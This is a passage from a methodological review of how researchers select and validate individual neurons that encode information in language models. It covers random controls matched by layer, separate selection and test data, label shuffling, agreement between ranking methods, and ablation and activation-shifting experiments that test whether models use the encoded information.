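| Llama 3 8B | all sizes | up to 128, but only slightly |
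| Qwen2.5 7B | all sizes | none |

The advantage on TriviaQA was greatest for the smallest sets. The neurons were selected using a ranking on a different dataset, CounterFact, so overfitting to the TriviaQA questions during selection can't explain their success.

With several thousand neurons, random selection did better than the ranking on CounterFact itself. Random sets from all layers had average AUROCs of 0.829 for Mistral, 0.753 for Qwen and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.825, 0.738 and 0.753 for the selected neurons. The lowest-ranked neurons scored only 0.51 to 0.52, so the ranking was still informative. But the selected neurons came mostly from the upper layers and may have repeated much of the same information.

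### Matching the control

How the random neurons are drawn can change the result. In the grammaticality study by Wang and colleagues, L1-selected neurons beat random sets of the same size. But many of the selected neurons were in the last layer, while the random ones came from all layers. Single-layer probes mostly worked best on middle layers, such as layer 11 in Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of choosing neurons with the effect of choosing layers. Random neurons from the last layer might have done worse than random neurons from the whole network, in which case the study understates how much the choice of neurons helped.

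A random control set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set. If a method picks two neurons from layer 10 and eight from layer 20, each random set should also have two from layer 10 and eight from layer 20. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) both match their random neurons this way. A second control that draws randomly from all layers is useful because it tests whether the whole method, including its choice of layers, beats random selection.

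The random neurons should also come from the same pool of candidates as the selected ones, and the researcher should train and tune probes on both sets in the same way. Because neurons that barely vary would do badly in any probe, *NeuroActiSep* adds a control group of neurons whose activations vary widely but whose selection scores are low. Their AUROCs were 0.57 to 0.60, well below those of the selected neurons, so high variance alone doesn't explain the ranking's success.

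Comparing the selected neurons with one random set is not enough, because some random sets score well by chance. If selection were useless, the selected set would beat all of five random sets one time in six. With 30 random sets, this would happen one time in 31, and with 250, one in 251. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* uses five random sets in its main results and ten in a closer check of one model. Five or ten sets are enough to reveal a large gap but give weak evidence about a small one. Researchers should report how many random sets matched or beat the selected one, as well as the random sets' average score.

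### Choosing and reporting on different data

Picking the best of thousands of candidates inflates its score, especially when there are few examples. Fan and colleagues used 70% of their data for training and 15% each for validation and testing. Their smallest category, plural proper nouns, had 204 positive and 204 negative examples, which leaves about 61 words for validation. With so few words, the best of 768 useless neurons would typically be about 70% accurate, compared with 53 or 54% on the 2,059 validation words for English tense.

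The researcher should therefore use the validation data to choose the neurons, the number of neurons, the layer, the penalty and the selection method, and use the test data only once, after making all these choices. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks that process brain recordings, follows this rule when choosing which stage of a network to probe. It also calculates how much higher the score would have been if the researchers had chosen the stage on the test data. This "selection penalty" is easy to compute and would help readers judge older probing studies that chose the best layer by its test score.

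Related examples can also leak information between the sets. For CounterFact, *NeuroActiSep* keeps all paraphrases of a fact in the same part of the data. Otherwise, a neuron that responded to one particular fact could look useful on held-out questions about the same fact. With cross-validation, the researcher has to select neurons again in each round, using only that round's training data, because selecting them once on all the data would let the held-out examples influence the choice.

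Shuffling the labels is a good check on the whole procedure. The researcher randomly reassigns the training and validation labels, selects neurons as usual, trains the final probe and tests it on the untouched test words. The accuracy should be close to chance. If it is consistently higher over many shuffles, the test data has probably influenced the selection.

The researcher should repeat the experiment with different random seeds, which control things like the data split, the choice of negative examples and the probe's starting weights. A single test score from 61 words is imprecise, with a standard error of almost four percentage points for a probe whose true accuracy is 90%. The repeats should include neuron selection, because methods such as L1 can choose quite different neurons from slightly different data. Retraining only the final probe may make the results look more stable than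 they are.

### Agreement between methods

Fan and colleagues tried to avoid classifiers altogether by measuring how well selection methods agree. Their reasoning is that neurons found by several methods are more likely to be informative. They used two scores:

- Average overlap is the average Jaccard index between a method's top neurons and those of each other method.
- NeuronVote first combines the methods into a single ranking. Each method gives the most points to its top neuron and fewer to each one below it. The score is the overlap between a method's top neurons and those with the most points.

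The table gives average scores for parts of speech in BERT, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons.

| Method | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| IoU | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Elastic net weights | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Probeless | 0.269 | 0.532 |

The Gaussian ranking agrees least with the others, though its agreement is still well above chance. Fan and colleagues suggest that it may be less faithful and needs further investigation. But Antverg and Belinkov found that a linear classifier using few neurons did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The two studies used different tasks and versions of BERT, but they suggest that a ranking can disagree with the others and still put good neurons at the top.

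Greedy search avoids near-copies of neurons it has already chosen, which is a good reason for its selections to differ from those of the other methods. In the earlier example with neurons A, B, C and a near-copy of C, methods that rank each neuron by its F-statistic would all choose C and its copy, so their selections would overlap completely. Exact search would choose A and B, which predict tense far better, but its overlap with the other methods would be zero.

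A method's score also depends on which other methods it is compared with. Three of the six real methods use the weights of a linear classifier and differ only in the penalty. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" and lower the score of a method that finds different neurons. Agreement can therefore be used to check that a ranking isn't random, but not to decide which ranking is best.

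### Information that the network uses

All of these tests concern encoded information, meaning information that a probe can extract. The network may not use that information. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the neurons' activations and observe the network's output.

Antverg and Belinkov did this in English, Spanish and French. They changed some neurons in one layer of multilingual BERT, ran the remaining layers and checked which word the model predicted. They counted a change as successful only if it altered the targeted attribute and kept the same basic word. For tense, changing "makes" to "made" would count, but changing it to "prepared" would not.

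They compared two kinds of change. Ablation sets the selected neurons to zero. Translation shifts them towards their average values for another label:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\left(\bar h_j^{\,\text{new}}-\bar h_j^{\,\text{old}}\right)$$

The bars mark average activations for the new and old labels. The coefficient α<sub>j</sub> is 8 for the highest-ranked neuron and decreases down the ranking.

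For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons caused errors in 49% of predictions, including 37% where the gender changed as intended. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions and never changed the gender. In most experiments, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero did not affect the output.

Redundancy could explain why ablation did so little. Setting a neuron to zero removes its information about gender, but the other neurons still indicate the original gender. Translation makes the selected neurons indicate the opposite gender, which can outweigh the rest. But a coefficient of 8 moves a neuron by eight times the usual difference between genders, so the result shows only that these neurons can influence gender. It doesn't show how much the network relies on them for ordinary text.

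The rankings performed differently here than in the probing experiments. The table gives the percentage of successful changes, with the number of shifted neurons in brackets. Antverg and Belinkov stopped counting neurons when shifting more brought little further gain.

| Attribute and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29 (50) | 25 (80) | 37 (50) |
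| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26 (130) | 16 (110) | 35 (60) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51 (60) | 41 (120) | 46 (30) |
| English number, layer 12 | 11 (130) | 4 (60) | 17 (110) |

Probeless usually did best, although it generally did worse than the other two rankings in the probing experiments. The Gaussian ranking, which was best for small probes, usually did worst. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless, and the Gaussian ranking again did worst.

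Part of Probeless's advantage may come from the test itself. Translation shifts each neuron in proportion to the difference between its label averages, and Probeless chooses the neurons with the largest differences. Its neurons therefore move further than those chosen by the other rankings. A fairer test would move every set of neurons by the same total distance.

Vankadaru and colleagues found almost no link between prediction and control. Changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero (−0.0002 to 0.0096). None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls, though some had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers to test. The experiments changed only one layer at a time, so broader changes might still work.

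### When removal does not remove the information

Ablation results are hard to interpret when other neurons hold the same information. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores a label twice, in two coordinates, and a probe that reads only the first. Deleting the first coordinate disables that probe, but a new probe can read the label from the second. The network's own performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate and stays the same if it reads the second, even though the label is still present in both cases.

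Jiang found this in small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. In one transformer, deleting the direction that a probe used reduced the network's accuracy on the bracket task by almost a third. A new probe trained after the deletion was still 100% accurate. The network evidently depended on that direction, but the information was also available elsewhere in the same layer.

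The remedy is to keep training new probes and deleting the directions they use until no linear probe does better than chance. When Jiang did this, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with less than 3% from deleting the same number of random directions. This is much stronger evidence that the models needed the information, although a nonlinear probe might still have recovered some of it.

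The same check works for neurons. After setting 50 neurons to zero, a researcher can train a new probe on the other 718. If the new probe still predicts gender well, an unchanged output shows only that the network can produce that output without those 50 neurons. The network may still be using the gender information in the rest.

### What a tighter estimate can and cannot settle

Retraining a probe for every candidate gives a tighter estimate of encoded information, but can't show whether the network uses that information. Suppose a network takes tense only from neuron C and ignores A and B. Greedy search that retrains its probes would eventually find A and B, and an exact solver with a weak penalty would choose them immediately. A and B do predict tense best, but changing them would not affect the network's output. Ranking neurons by raw mean difference would put A and C at the top, so this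 simpler method would include C, the only neuron that matters for editing.

The mean difference won't always work this well, since the network might instead rely on the difference between A and B. A researcher who wants to edit a model should therefore take candidates from several rankings, change their activations, and compare the effects with those of changing random neurons in the same layers.
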